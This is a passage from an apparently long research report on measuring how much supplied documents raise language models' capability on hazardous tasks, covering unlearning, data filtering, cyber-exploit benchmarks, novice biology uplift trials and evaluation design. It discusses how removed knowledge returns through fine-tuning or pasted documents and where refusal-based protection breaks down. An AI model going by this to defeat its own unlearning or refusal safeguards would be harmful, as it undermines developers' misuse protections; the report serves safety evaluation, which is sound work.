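| 1.7 billion, 2.5 billion tokens | Kept | 33.4 | 55.9 | 22.5 |
| 1.7 billion, 2.5 billion tokens | Replaced | 1.8 | 59.8 | 58.0 |
| 1.7 billion, 20 billion tokens | Kept | 27.5 | 49.8 | 22.3 |
| 1.7 billion, 20 billion tokens | Replaced | 1.9 | 56.7 | 54.8 |

The "knowledgeless" models recalled almost nothing, but they did slightly better than their twins when given the passage. They also relied more on outside sources. On another set of questions, the researchers gave a search tool to a knowledgeless model and its twin, each with 1.7 billion weights. The knowledgeless model used the tool 56 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for its twin, and answered 44.9 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 38.2 per cent.

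The table also helps to explain why closed-book tests seem more informative than they are. Among the ordinary models in the table, the larger ones did better both with and without the passage. An evaluator who had seen only such models could reasonably predict one score from the other, because the training that gives a model more facts usually makes it a better reader too. Replacing the names made one score a poor guide to the other. After training on 2.5 billion tokens, the knowledgeless models with 135 million and 1.7 billion weights were 1.4 points apart without the passage and 43.7 points apart with it. A closed-book score is thus least informative about models whose developers have deliberately removed knowledge, which are the models developers most want to check this way.

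Part of this contrast comes from the procedure. Cohen and colleagues also replaced the names in the test questions and restored them in the answers. A question about where a famous person was born became a question about where PERSON184 was born, which nobody could answer without a passage. The closed-book scores would therefore have been close to zero even if the models had picked up some facts about the person. The researchers also fine-tuned every model on practice questions from each test, and the passages were short. The experiment shows that a model can learn to read without storing many facts about named things, but not that the same is true of a technical field, where much of the knowledge concerns processes and quantities and has no names to replace.

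### Unlearned models with the facts supplied

Unlearning can have the opposite effect and leave a model unable to use a document that a model which had never learned the material could use. Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2025), in *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, tested six unlearning methods on two models, Gemma-2B-IT and Qwen3-8B. They taught the models facts about fictional authors, then applied each method to remove 5 per cent of those facts. They then asked about the removed facts, once directly and once with the relevant fact in the prompt.

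All six methods made the models worse at using the supplied fact. Gemma lost between 15.5 and 100 per cent of its original performance, depending on the method. After RMU, Gemma responded to one question by repeating a meaningless syllable, even though the prompt contained the answer. A method called UNDIAL did the least damage. It trains the model towards different responses, whereas most of the others penalise it for producing the original ones. UNDIAL was also less effective at making the model forget.

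Peng and colleagues then showed that the damage was avoidable. Unlearning methods typically adjust the weights to increase the model's error on the removed facts while keeping its error low on everything else. They added a third term, so that training minimises

−λ₁(error on removed facts) + λ₂(error on other facts) + λ₃(divergence from the original model when the fact is in the prompt),

where λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ set the importance of each aim. The divergence is the same Kullback–Leibler measure that Eyuboglu and colleagues used to compress documents. The researchers added the term to three of the methods and had another model grade the answers from 0 to 1. With the fact supplied, the average grade rose from 0.54 to 0.98 for Gemma and from 0.62 to 0.97 for Qwen. Without it, the grades changed by only about 2 and 3 percentage points.

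For RMU alone, the difference was larger. Its grades with the fact supplied were below 0.05 for both models, and the added term raised them to 0.99 for Gemma and 0.97 for Qwen. A closed-book test would have shown little difference between a model that could barely use a supplied fact and one that used it almost perfectly. This is stronger evidence than the comparison of knowledgeless models, because the two versions started from the same model and lost the same facts.

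This is still evidence about lookup, because the prompt stated the answer almost word for word and the added training used the removed facts with their supporting text, much as the test did. The facts were also harmless. Peng and colleagues are concerned with material such as a copyrighted chapter or a person's records, which a developer may have to erase from the weights although a user may legitimately supply it. They consider a model defective if it cannot use such text when it is supplied, but circuit breaking is meant to produce that same inability for developers worried about biological threats.

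These results contradict the claim by Shumailov and colleagues in *UnUnlearning* that if a user can reintroduce knowledge after perfect unlearning, imperfect unlearning can only make matters worse. Perfect unlearning leaves a model that is ignorant of the subject but otherwise intact, while several imperfect methods leave one that breaks down whenever the subject comes up. This breakdown provides some protection, though it may not last.

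*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) reports another case in which a prompt failed to restore what unlearning had suppressed. After unlearning, the score of a model with 6 billion weights fell from 78.9 to almost zero on one task. Putting five examples from the removed material in the prompt left the score at 0.01, while further training raised it to 78.2. The examples showed the kind of question but did not necessarily supply the answers, so they were a weaker aid than a relevant document. Still, an evaluator who had tried only prompts would have concluded that the ability was gone. Supplying documents tests something that a weight-only evaluation leaves out, but it does not replace fine-tuning tests.

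### How much a failing model still has to learn

A model that fails without documents may be close to succeeding or a long way off, and its score may not show which. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (Marosi and Antal, 2026) studied this by withholding single skills during training. In chess, some models were trained only on games without checks. At the first check in a new game, these models ranked the move actually played above every other legal reply in 65 to 68 per cent of games, compared with 68 to 71 per cent for models trained on all games. The models trained without checks had learned from ordinary positions most of what they needed to choose between legal replies, although they also gave illegal moves a good deal of probability.

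The researchers then trained the models on the withheld material and measured how much of it each needed to reach a set level. A 7-billion-weight model had trained on text with 97 per cent of the documents about the programming language Rust removed. It predicted Rust terms with 52 per cent accuracy, compared with 76 per cent for an unfiltered model. It closed half of this gap using 2.1 per cent of the tokens that the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy from scratch.

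A model's score on the withheld skill hardly predicted how much material it would need. In pairs of models with scores close to the minimum, the scores correctly predicted which model would need less material in 53 per cent of cases, when chance would give 50. A measure of general progress was right in 85 per cent. This measure is the log odds of the level to be reached minus the log odds of an equally advanced model that had trained on the skill all along. Log odds are ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability a model gives to correct responses. If the level is 0.5 and the comparison model reaches 0.73, the result is 0 − 1 = −1. In chess and ordinary web text, each further decrease of 1 in this measure reduced the material needed about tenfold.

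As models improved overall, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened, which would make a filter look more effective on a closed-book test. But the more advanced models also needed less material to close that gap. Rathi and Radford had found both trends in medicine.

These findings are compatible with the resistance of the Deep Ignorance models. Marosi and Antal point out that 300 million tokens is only 0.055 per cent of what those models had trained on, whereas their Rust model received up to 13 per cent of its training tokens after the filter was removed. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) applies the same idea to models of biological sequences, measuring a filter by the computation needed to undo it. This gives a developer more information than the score immediately after filtering.

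In all these experiments the material came back through training, so the amounts don't apply to documents in the context window. But a model also has to use what it learned elsewhere to understand a supplied document, and a more advanced model would probably need less explanation from it. Nobody has established this by giving long documents to filtered models that vary in how advanced they are.

### Protection that survives the documents

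If documents can replace missing knowledge, a developer has to rely partly on the model refusing to use them. Lee, Han and Yun argue that removing knowledge makes refusal worse, because a model has to know a subject to tell its dangerous questions from its harmless ones. They trained models on hazardous material marked with a special token, and taught them to answer hazardous questions when the token was present and refuse them otherwise. Without the token, their 14-billion-weight model scored 17.9 per cent on WMDP-Bio, lower than after RMU, although it had kept the knowledge. It refused 33 of 166 questions from a general virology test, compared with 97 for a model trained only to refuse.

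Rathi and Radford found that a model can learn to refuse questions about a subject it knows little about. After the same training in refusing medical questions, models trained with medical tokens removed refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of other questions. Rathi and Radford suggest that the filtered models only had to distinguish familiar text from unfamiliar text. But these models were poor at telling medical fields apart, so a developer could not easily have taught them to refuse questions about one field and answer questions about another. That would matter when a user supplies a long collection of documents with only a few dangerous pages.

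A developer could also benefit from a filtered model's ability to use the documents it is given. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could connect such a model to a library of sensitive documents for trusted users, such as biologists, and withhold the library from everyone else. Untrusted users would then get a model with little knowledge of the subject. This protects against misuse only to the extent that those users can't find the same documents elsewhere and paste them in.

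## How much difference do supplied documents make on hazardous tasks?

A document can fill an obvious gap in a filtered model's knowledge. A model with its specialist knowledge intact may already have stored most of what the document contains, in which case supplying it should matter less. Results from a harmless field give a rough idea of how much less.

### Retrieval in fusion research

In *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications*, Radha, Meyerhofer and colleagues (2026) tested language models on inertial confinement fusion, in which a powerful laser or other driver compresses a fuel capsule until atomic nuclei in the fuel fuse. The 250 questions require explanations, calculations, derivations and equations, and only one is multiple-choice. Each model had three attempts at every question. Three judge models graded the answers without being told which model wrote them. An answer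 could score no more than 40 out of 100 if at least two judges found a serious physics error, even when its final number was right.

Two models answered the questions both without documents and with literature that a research program, either URSA or Open Deep Research, had found for them.

| Model | No documents | Literature from URSA | Literature from Open Deep Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 34.7 | 48.5 | 49.4 |
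| GPT-5.4 | 63.2 | 63.9 | 64.5 |

Gemma 4, the smaller model, gained about 14 points with either program because it made fewer serious physics errors. GPT-5.4 gained about one point, which is not statistically significant.

Retrieval compares well with training a model on the subject. Radha and colleagues also trained a model called Prospero on about 17 billion tokens of scientific papers and then on about a million practice questions, mostly in mathematics and general science. This training raised its score by 10.7 points. Gemma 4 gained more than that from retrieval without further training, though the comparison is loose because Prospero started from a different model.

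GPT-5.4 still lost more than a third of the marks, so it had room to improve. On the numerical questions, the judges found serious errors in 58 to 71 per cent of answers, depending on the model. A paper can supply the right equation, but the model still has to choose suitable physical assumptions and calculate correctly. Those steps probably held GPT-5.4 back more than missing facts did.

### Why the gain shrinks, and when it should not

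A simple model of the process shows why stored knowledge reduces the gain. Suppose each question needs one specialised fact. Let k be the share of questions for which the model has stored that fact, and d the chance that the documents supply a missing fact and the model finds it. Let a be the chance that the model answers correctly once it has the fact. The score is ka without documents and [k + (1 − k)d]a with them, so the open-book gain is

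G = (1 − k)da.

With d = 0.6, a model with k = 0.6 and a = 0.58 improves from 35 to 49 per cent, much like Gemma 4. A model with k = 0.97 and a = 0.65 improves from 63 to 64 per cent, much like GPT-5.4. These values are only illustrative, because others would fit the scores equally well.

If the questions instead concern unpublished measurements, k is 0 for both models, and both score zero without documents. With documents, the weaker model reaches 35 per cent and the stronger one 39 per cent. The stronger model now gains more, because it is better at using the facts and has no stored knowledge to make the documents redundant. CL-bench is close to this case, since GPT-5.1 could solve almost none of its tasks without the documents.

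Radha and colleagues make the same exception. They point out that retrieval gives even a strong model access to recent results and local data, such as reports of individual experiments and calibrations of particular instruments. Their test could hardly measure this benefit, because expert-written questions tend to cover established knowledge. They also note that published papers favour successful experiments and sometimes contradict one another, so someone still has to judge which retrieved evidence is sound. The formula leaves this problem out, and under it documents can never lower performance, although a Guarani grammar made Gemini's translations worse.

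This suggests that, on hazardous subjects, closed-book and open-book tests may give fairly similar results when the model is strong, its developer has not removed the knowledge, and the relevant facts are widely published. The closed-book test is more likely to understate the capability when the material is obscure, newer than the training data, or private to the model's users.

### Security tasks at four levels of information

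Computer security provides a more direct measurement because some of its benchmarks vary how much information the model gets about each task. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,507 known flaws from 188 software projects. For each flaw, an agent must produce an input that crashes the faulty version of the program but not the repaired version. The agent always gets the faulty version's source code, and any other information it gets depends on the level.

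| Level | Information besides the source code | Tasks solved by an agent using GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 3.5% |
| 1 | A short description of the flaw | 9.4% |
| 2 | Also a record of where the program crashed | Well above level 1 |
| 3 | Also the repair and the repaired source code | Well above level 1 |

The descriptions have a median length of only 24 words, yet they multiplied the success rate by more than two and a half. The source code has a median length of about 387,000 lines, which even at three tokens a line would overflow a million-token context window, so the agent has to search it. A few words about where to look and what kind of mistake to look for can greatly shorten that search.

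Part of this increase reflects scoring rather than knowledge, because the description also tells the agent which flaw will earn credit. At level 0, an agent may find a different but real flaw, yet the attempt counts as a failure if the resulting input also crashes the repaired version. Across all their tests, Wang and colleagues found 759 inputs that crashed repaired versions, and traced some of them to previously unreported flaws. An attacker would have counted those as successes, so the level 0 score understates what an agent can do without a description.

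The increase was also smaller for flaws disclosed after GPT-4.1's training data ended. The model solved 5 of the 142 tasks based on these flaws without a description and 8 with one. A difference of three tasks could easily be chance, so these results neither confirm nor rule out a sizeable benefit.

Researchers disagree about which level is most realistic. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) uses level 1, on the grounds that levels 2 and 3 leak parts of the solution. That is reasonable for a developer who has a bug report but has not yet written the repair. Wang and colleagues designed level 3 for cases where the repair is public but many users have not installed it. Attackers routinely study repairs to learn what was wrong, so a test of hazardous capability that withholds this public document may underestimate what they could do.

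More information does not always help. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) points out that a misleading description can send the agent after the wrong flaw. Reasoning effort also affects the score. Given a description both times, GPT-5 solved 7.7 per cent of a 300-task sample with minimal reasoning and 22.0 per cent with high reasoning, a larger increase than GPT-4.1 gained from the description. Both models are now old, and the effects may be larger or smaller in current ones.

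### When the score without a description is already high

*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar comparison with 40 severe flaws in web applications. In one setting, the agent is given only its goal. In the other, it also gets the flaw's description from a public US government database.

Published figures differ on how much the description helps. A table in *CyberEvolver* (2026) lists the best result among the three agents that Zhu and colleagues tested as 10.0 per cent of the tasks (four tasks) without a description and 12.5 per cent (five tasks) with one. In their introduction, Zhu and colleagues also give 13 per cent with a description, after five attempts at each task. Their results section, however, gives up to 13 per cent without a description and 25 per cent with one. The benefit might therefore be one task or about five.

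Newer models have little to gain from the description. The same table lists a 90 per cent success rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, on 34 of the tasks, with neither a description nor the source code, so a description could add at most 10 points. *CyberEvolver* cautions that the table's entries come from different set-ups, so the rise from 10 to 90 per cent is not a controlled measurement of progress.

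A model's score without supplied documents can still reflect documents in its training data. All 40 flaws became public in May and June 2024, well over a year before GPT-5.3-Codex appeared, so its training data may well have contained the descriptions that the test withheld. If so, part of its 90 per cent score came from stored knowledge of these flaws, and it might do worse on new ones without a description. In the formula, k could be high for old flaws and much lower for new ones.

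### The person who could read the documents

All these tests measure how well the model performs, not how much it helps someone who has the same documents. O'Brien and colleagues raised this objection to their own open-book test.

The objection concerns a different quantity from the open-book gain. Let H(D) be the success rate of people who have the documents D, and H(M, D) their success rate when they also have the model M. The uplift is

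U = H(M, D) − H(D).

The documents stay the same, and only access to the model changes.

Suppose technicians with the Harrow 40's manual can clear 10 of 40 faults, and 28 if they also have a model. The uplift is 45 percentage points. The maker's engineers clear 36 faults with the manual alone and 37 with the manual and the model, an uplift of 2.5 points. The model and its open-book gain are the same in both cases. Uplift can also be large when the open-book gain is small. GPT-5.4 gained almost nothing from fusion papers, but someone with no training in physics might still do far better with the papers and GPT-5.4 than with the papers alone.

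The usual reply to the objection is that a novice may not be able to find, combine or apply specialist text, as with the note on page 301 of the manual. This reply is stronger for long collections written for experts than for short, plain instructions.

The objection also assumes that the person would do the work. In CyberGym, the agent reads the description, searches the code and tests its own attempts. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that experts need about five hours to reproduce a known flaw from a public report. They estimate that running one model on all 1,507 tasks costs about $3,000, or $2 a task, which is roughly $21 for each task solved at GPT-4.1's success rate. An expert who could manage without the agent might still use it to attempt many more tasks, so uplift can mean saving time as well as gaining new abilities.

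Finding out how far the reply holds for novices requires experiments with people. Two trials published in February 2026 tested novices on biology tasks and had very different results.

### Novices answering questions

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who could use language models with novices who had only the internet and other ordinary sources. Ten people, mostly with backgrounds in the humanities or social sciences, answered written questions and alternated between the two conditions. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, worked on longer tasks, usually one each, under a single condition. The models included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

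Access to models raised accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent, a factor of about three and a half. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. An accuracy of 5 per cent means odds of 0.05/0.95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, or an accuracy of about 18 per cent.

| Test | Score without models (%) | Score with models (%) |
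|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1 | 27.7 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4 | 41.3 |
| One coding task in ABC-Bench | 16.7 | 77.8 |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2 | 53.4 |

The low scores in the first two rows partly reflect strict grading. Each question lists 4 to 10 statements, and an answer counts as correct only if it selects all the true ones and no others. With six statements, random guessing would succeed on average once in 64 attempts.

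Novices with models outscored experts without them on three of the four tests that had expert results. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the experts scored 22.2 per cent. However, the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to an hour and a half, so the comparison favours the novices.

These results count against the simplest form of the objection, because having access to documents in principle was evidently not enough to answer most questions correctly. The control group had ample time and could search the open internet, including any freely available scientific literature, but still got most questions wrong.

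The trial is good evidence of uplift from models, but weak evidence about how much supplied documents add to it. On a test of molecular biology, the best model, working alone from a plain prompt, scored 49.2 per cent, while novices with models scored 25.3 per cent. The models seem to have stored much of the knowledge these questions needed. People often failed to get it out of them, but a closed-book test would have detected it.

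The study's records of how people worked suggest where the help came from. Among participants with models, 93.5 per cent reported using them for research and 80.5 per cent for direct answers to key questions. When asked what was most useful, 35 per cent chose explanations of concepts, 25 per cent chose finding information and only 12 per cent chose detecting errors. Yet an automated analysis of participants' written responses found that corrections of major errors were 37 percentage points more common with models. The interval around that estimate is 6 to 67 points, which supports little more than the direction of the effect.

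### Novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether such help carries over to physical work. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks that stand in for stages of virology work. They received safety training but no protocols or technical guidance. The staff who judged their results did not know who had used a model.

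The main measure was whether people completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four people with models did (5.2 per cent), compared with five without (6.6 per cent). A difference of one person is no evidence that the models lowered the success rate. With so few successes, the trial was also unlikely to detect a moderate benefit. If models had doubled the odds of success, it would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of producing a statistically significant result.

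A measure like this could easily miss a small improvement in each task. Suppose models raised the chance of success in each of the three tasks from 40 to 50 per cent, and the tasks were independent. The chance of completing all three would nearly double, from 6.4 to 12.5 per cent. But in groups of this size, that would mean about five people compared with ten, a difference that could well be due to luck.

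The group with models did slightly better on the less demanding measures. In cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), 68.8 per cent of them succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. The researchers also tracked 22 steps within the tasks, and for 21 of these, a larger share of the group with models completed the step. Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all five tasks and estimated that models multiply the chance of success in a typical task by about 1.4. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so models could slightly reduce the chance of success or substantially increase it. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had completed the tasks, which makes it weaker evidence than the measure they had registered in advance.

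### Why the two trials differ

Chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference. If models had multiplied the odds of completing the core sequence by 4.16, as they did for written answers, about 17 of the 77 people with models would have completed it, but only four did. Model quality isn't the main explanation either, since both trials used leading models from mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

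The most obvious difference is the kind of task. A participant can copy a correct answer on a written test without understanding it, but in a laboratory they have to carry out the advice by hand, notice when something looks wrong and work out what to change. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single model. Demonstrations may teach hands-on technique better than text from a model or a manual.

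The models also made mistakes that the novices couldn't easily catch. In one task, participants had to select DNA fragments and reagents from an inventory. People with models submitted their first requests sooner, but they were about as likely as the others to request the right materials, because the models often suggested wrong ones. An expert might have noticed these errors. A written test penalizes such mistakes less, because a wrong answer affects only one question, while a wrong material can ruin weeks of work.

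Poor elicitation probably contributed to the results in both trials. About 40 per cent of the laboratory participants with access to models never uploaded an image to them. But heavier use of the models did not predict success in cell culture, so more use alone might not have helped. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their results as a worst-case estimate, because users, models and tools are all improving.

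The laboratory trial therefore limits what we can infer from high scores on written tests, open-book or not. It is much less relevant to computer attacks, where an agent can do the work itself and see at once whether an attempt succeeded.

### The same paper with and without a model

In both trials, the control group had access to the open internet. A participant who failed might never have found the right document, or might have found it but been unable to use it. The objection from O'Brien and colleagues concerns someone who already has the document. Testing it requires giving a fixed set of documents to all participants and a model to only some of them.

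One task in the trial by Zhang and colleagues comes close to testing the effect of supplied documents. For Long-Form Virology, an extended planning exercise, the organisers gave every participant the published paper on which the task was based and up to two hours to study it. It was the only one of the eight tests in which participants with models did no better than those without. The group without models scored 58.2 per cent and the group with them 53.4 per cent, which the researchers regard as statistically similar. They suggest that supplying the paper meant participants had to interpret literature rather than search for it, and that models would have been more useful for the search.

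If that explanation is right, O'Brien and colleagues' objection holds in this case, and much of the models' benefit in other tasks may have come from finding information. But only 15 people took part, all with technical backgrounds, and they had a single paper that someone had already identified as the right one. A model might help people much more if they had a hundred papers and didn't know which ones mattered.

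The organisers also did not give the paper to the models, which had to find suitable literature themselves. The experiment compared people who had the paper with people who had the paper and a model that had not been given it, so it could not show what a model adds when the paper is in its context window. A fuller comparison would give two groups of novices the same collection of documents and let one group also supply it to a model. A third group with the model but no collection would help separate the benefit of the documents from what the model had learned in training.

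## How is a test with supplied documents designed?

The evaluator first decides whose documents to supply, because the same model could help people with different documents to very different degrees. For example, the owner of a Harrow 40 has the 320-page manual, the maker's engineers also have unpublished repair records, and a hobbyist may have only a forum post that quotes two of the manual's pages. The evaluator then chooses a harmless task that needs the same skills as the hazardous one, confirms that the model has not stored the answers, runs the model under several conditions, scores its answers and interprets the differences.

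### Whose documents

The assumption about the user should be specific enough that another evaluator would assemble nearly the same collection of documents. It should cover which documents the user has, whether anyone has sorted them, which tools the user can use, how many attempts they can make and how much they already know. O'Brien and colleagues gave each model the one abstract that contained the answer, which in effect assumes that the user has already found the right paper. A test meant to represent a novice might instead supply everything a novice could plausibly download, including irrelevant or wrong papers.

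Recording the assumed user in advance stops the evaluator from choosing, after seeing the scores, the user who makes the model look safest or most alarming. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) proposes a protocol for registering AI evaluations before running them, and for a test with supplied documents, the registration should include the list of documents. Official guidance doesn't always cover this stage. The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excludes both building evaluations and interpreting results from its scope.

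### A harmless task with the same demands

A proxy task is a safer task meant to require the same skill as the hazardous one. To choose it, specialists describe the hazardous task in general terms only: how many passages a person has to combine, how unfamiliar the vocabulary is, whether exceptions matter and how much calculation there is. The evaluator then looks for a harmless document that is similar in these respects. For example, answering what fault 17 means requires one passage of the Harrow 40's manual, while answering how to clear it on unit 1340 requires three, one of which reverses another. If the hazardous task resembles the second question, a proxy made up of questions like the first will make the model seem more capable than it is.

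*Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* (2026), a benchmark from ByteDance and the research community M-A-P, shows how to write harder questions. Doctoral students took recent theoretical papers and wrote questions that require several concepts from the works those papers cite. For each question they assembled an average of 6.5 documents. Some contain the necessary concepts, while others cover the same topic without them. No document may state the answer. Models did worse as the number of necessary concepts rose, even when they were given a list of the concepts, so an evaluator can adjust the difficulty by changing that number.

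Such questions are expensive. The project paid 2,500 yuan for each question and 350 for each review, so 200 questions with one review each would cost 570,000 yuan.

Even a careful match between the proxy and the hazardous task rests on judgement. Evaluators can check the match by running several models on both the proxy and a small, restricted set of questions written by specialists, then comparing how the two tests rank the models. With only half a dozen models, agreement would be weak evidence, because more capable models tend to do better on both tests.

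### Confirming that the answers are not stored

The simplest check is to ask the questions without documents, and the evaluator should use the same model that will take the test. *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* kept a question only if a screening model failed it three times without help, yet the 14 models in the main experiment answered 55.9 per cent of the questions correctly, on average, without documents. Three failures are weak evidence even about the screening model, since a model that gets a question right 30 per cent of the time has a 34 per cent chance (0.7³) of failing it three times in a row.

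The evaluator can also use invented, altered or obscure material that the model is unlikely to have stored, as CL-bench does. *SynthWorlds* (2025) builds two parallel collections with matching tasks, one about real people and places and one about invented ones. If a model scores P_R on the real collection and P_S on the invented one, P_R − P_S estimates how much its stored knowledge contributes.

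An altered copy of a manual works similarly. If the original links fault 17 to the tile and the copy links it to the lamp, a model using the copy should answer "lamp". A model that still answers "tile" may have stored the original, or may have failed to override its prior knowledge with the document.

A simple program can provide another baseline. Aycock and colleagues included translations made without a language model, by looking up each word in a dictionary. Translations into Kalamang made this way scored 18.9, compared with 11.0 for Gemini without documents. Anyone with the documents and a search function may therefore be able to achieve part of an open-book score. For multiple-choice questions, the evaluator also needs to know how often a model can pick the right answer from the options alone.

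### Five conditions

The core of the test is to put the same questions to the same model under five conditions.

| Condition | What the model gets with the question | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|
| No documents | Nothing | The baseline: stored knowledge and guessing |
| Unrelated text | Neutral text with as many tokens as the full documents | Compared with no documents: the effect of length |
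| Right passage | Only the passage or passages that the question needs | Compared with no documents: the gain available once someone else has found the material |
| Full documents | The whole collection | Compared with unrelated text: the value of the content at equal length. Compared with the right passage: the cost of having to find it |
| Search | A tool for searching the same collection | Compared with full documents: the effect of reading selected parts instead of everything |

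The wording of the question, the model's settings and the scoring stay the same throughout. For the repair of fault 17, the "right passage" means pages 212, 88 and 301 together. Without page 301, the repair would be impossible, and the test would understate how much the model can gain from the documents.

*Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* used conditions close to some of these. The models it tested averaged 55.9 per cent without documents, 51.2 per cent with the whole set, 62.9 per cent with only the relevant documents, and 75.4 per cent with just a list of the concepts. An evaluator who ran only the first two conditions would have concluded that the documents were useless. The other two show that the models could use the content once someone had separated the relevant material from the rest.

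The averages also hide opposite effects on individual models. The whole set raised GPT-5.2's score from 65.8 to 71.1 per cent but lowered Gemini 3 Pro's from 64.2 to 53.7 per cent. Part of the drop may come from the procedure, because a program by default shortened long texts to 30,000 characters by removing the middle. An evaluator should confirm that the model received the whole text before blaming it for missing something.

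The choice of unrelated text, or filler, can change the result considerably. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, hid a sentence giving the four-digit code for a river or other item in up to 32,000 tokens of filler, then asked small open models for the code. With neutral filler, a model with 1.5 billion weights was right at least 96 per cent of the time at lengths from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. With filler of similar sentences, some of which gave the river a different code, its accuracy at those lengths fell to between 11 and 21 per cent. Another instrument's manual would therefore be poor filler for the Harrow 40, because it might also list a fault 17.

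Filling the input with whitespace can lower scores more than filling it with neutral text. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the same model scored 59.1 per cent with no filler, 57.5 per cent with neutral text and 36.0 per cent with whitespace, in inputs of about 4,000 tokens.

Researchers disagree about whether the length of an input lowers performance by itself. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that performance on mathematics, question answering and programming fell by 13.9 to 85 per cent as inputs grew, even when the models could retrieve everything relevant. The losses persisted when the researchers replaced the filler with whitespace or hid it from attention. Liu found that hiding the filler can itself lower performance. In one model, hiding it reduced retrieval accuracy by 46 points at 32,000 tokens, while the same filler caused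 no loss when visible. But Liu's main results come from one simple retrieval task and models with at most 3 billion weights, so length may still impair reasoning. Measuring the effect in each test is safer than assuming it is zero.

### Versions with parts removed

Evaluators can also remove parts of the full documents to see which ones the model relies on. They could split the Harrow 40's manual much as Aycock and colleagues split the Kalamang grammar, making one version without the sample repairs and another without the explanations of how the instrument works. If the score hardly changes without the explanations but falls by half without the sample repairs, the model is probably working by analogy with the examples. It might then gain much less from a document without examples.

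Removing text also shortens the input, so the evaluator should fill the gap with neutral text of equal length. Both versions should include any definitions needed to understand the remaining text. Otherwise the model may fail because "tile" is undefined, and the evaluator may wrongly conclude that the model cannot use explanations.

### An invented example with 200 questions

The following figures are invented. An evaluator writes 200 questions about the Harrow 40, each with four options, and runs a model once under each condition.

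| Condition | Correct answers out of 200 | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No documents | 52 | 26 |
| Unrelated text | 48 | 24 |
| Full manual | 118 | 59 |
| Search | 110 | 55 |
| Right passage | 160 | 80 |

The open-book gain is 59 − 26 = 33 percentage points. With the right passage, the model gains 80 − 26 = 54 points. The share of the available gain that it achieves with the full manual is therefore

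(59 − 26) / (80 − 26) = 33/54, or 61 per cent.

Random guessing would get about 50 questions right, so the model knew almost none of the answers beforehand. Because the scores include lucky guesses, the 33-point gain understates the improvement in what the model knows. If the model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, its score is k + 0.25(1 − k). On this assumption, k rises from about 1 per cent without the manual to 45 per cent with it, a gain of 44 points. The 61 per cent doesn't change, because the correction increases both gains by the same proportion.

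That percentage is useful only when the available gain is fairly large. In *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox*, the relevant documents alone raised the average score by 7 points and the whole set lowered it by 4.7, so the percentage would be minus 67. The score with the right passage is also not a true ceiling, since models in that benchmark scored even higher with a list of concepts.

The scores of 52 and 48 are both at the level of guessing, so they could hardly show any harm from length. A more sensitive check is to place the right passage inside the unrelated text. If the model then answered 154 questions correctly, length would account for only 6 of the 42 questions lost when the model gets the full manual instead of the right passage alone. The other 36 would probably reflect distracting material in the manual, such as similar fault tables for different units.

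The model still gets 40 questions wrong when it is given the right passage. In some cases, it may have failed to apply the passage. Others may be bad questions, with two defensible answers or a missing page, so someone who knows the instrument should examine all 40 before anyone interprets the errors.

### The uncertainty of the gain

The standard error measures how much the gain would typically vary from one set of 200 questions to another. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a formula for comparing two models on the same questions, and it works equally well for one model under two conditions. It requires the result for each question as well as the totals.

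| | Right with the manual | Wrong with the manual |
|---|---|---|
| Right without the manual | 44 | 8 |
| Wrong without the manual | 74 | 74 |

The model gained 74 questions and lost 8. Let dᵢ be 1 for a question it gained, −1 for a question it lost and 0 for any other. The mean of these, d̄, is (74 − 8)/200 = 0.33, and the paired standard error is

SE = √[Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² / (n(n − 1))].

The sum is 82 − 200 × 0.33² = 60.2, so SE = √[60.2/(200 × 199)] = 0.039, or 3.9 percentage points. A 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from 25.4 to 40.6 points. If the evaluator had kept only the two totals and treated them as independent, the standard error would have been 4.7 points.

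The difference between search and the full manual is much less certain. Suppose that with search, the model correctly answered 20 questions it had missed with the full manual, but missed 28 it had answered correctly. Its score would change by −4 points, with an interval from about −11 to 3, so the evaluator could not say which method suits the model better.

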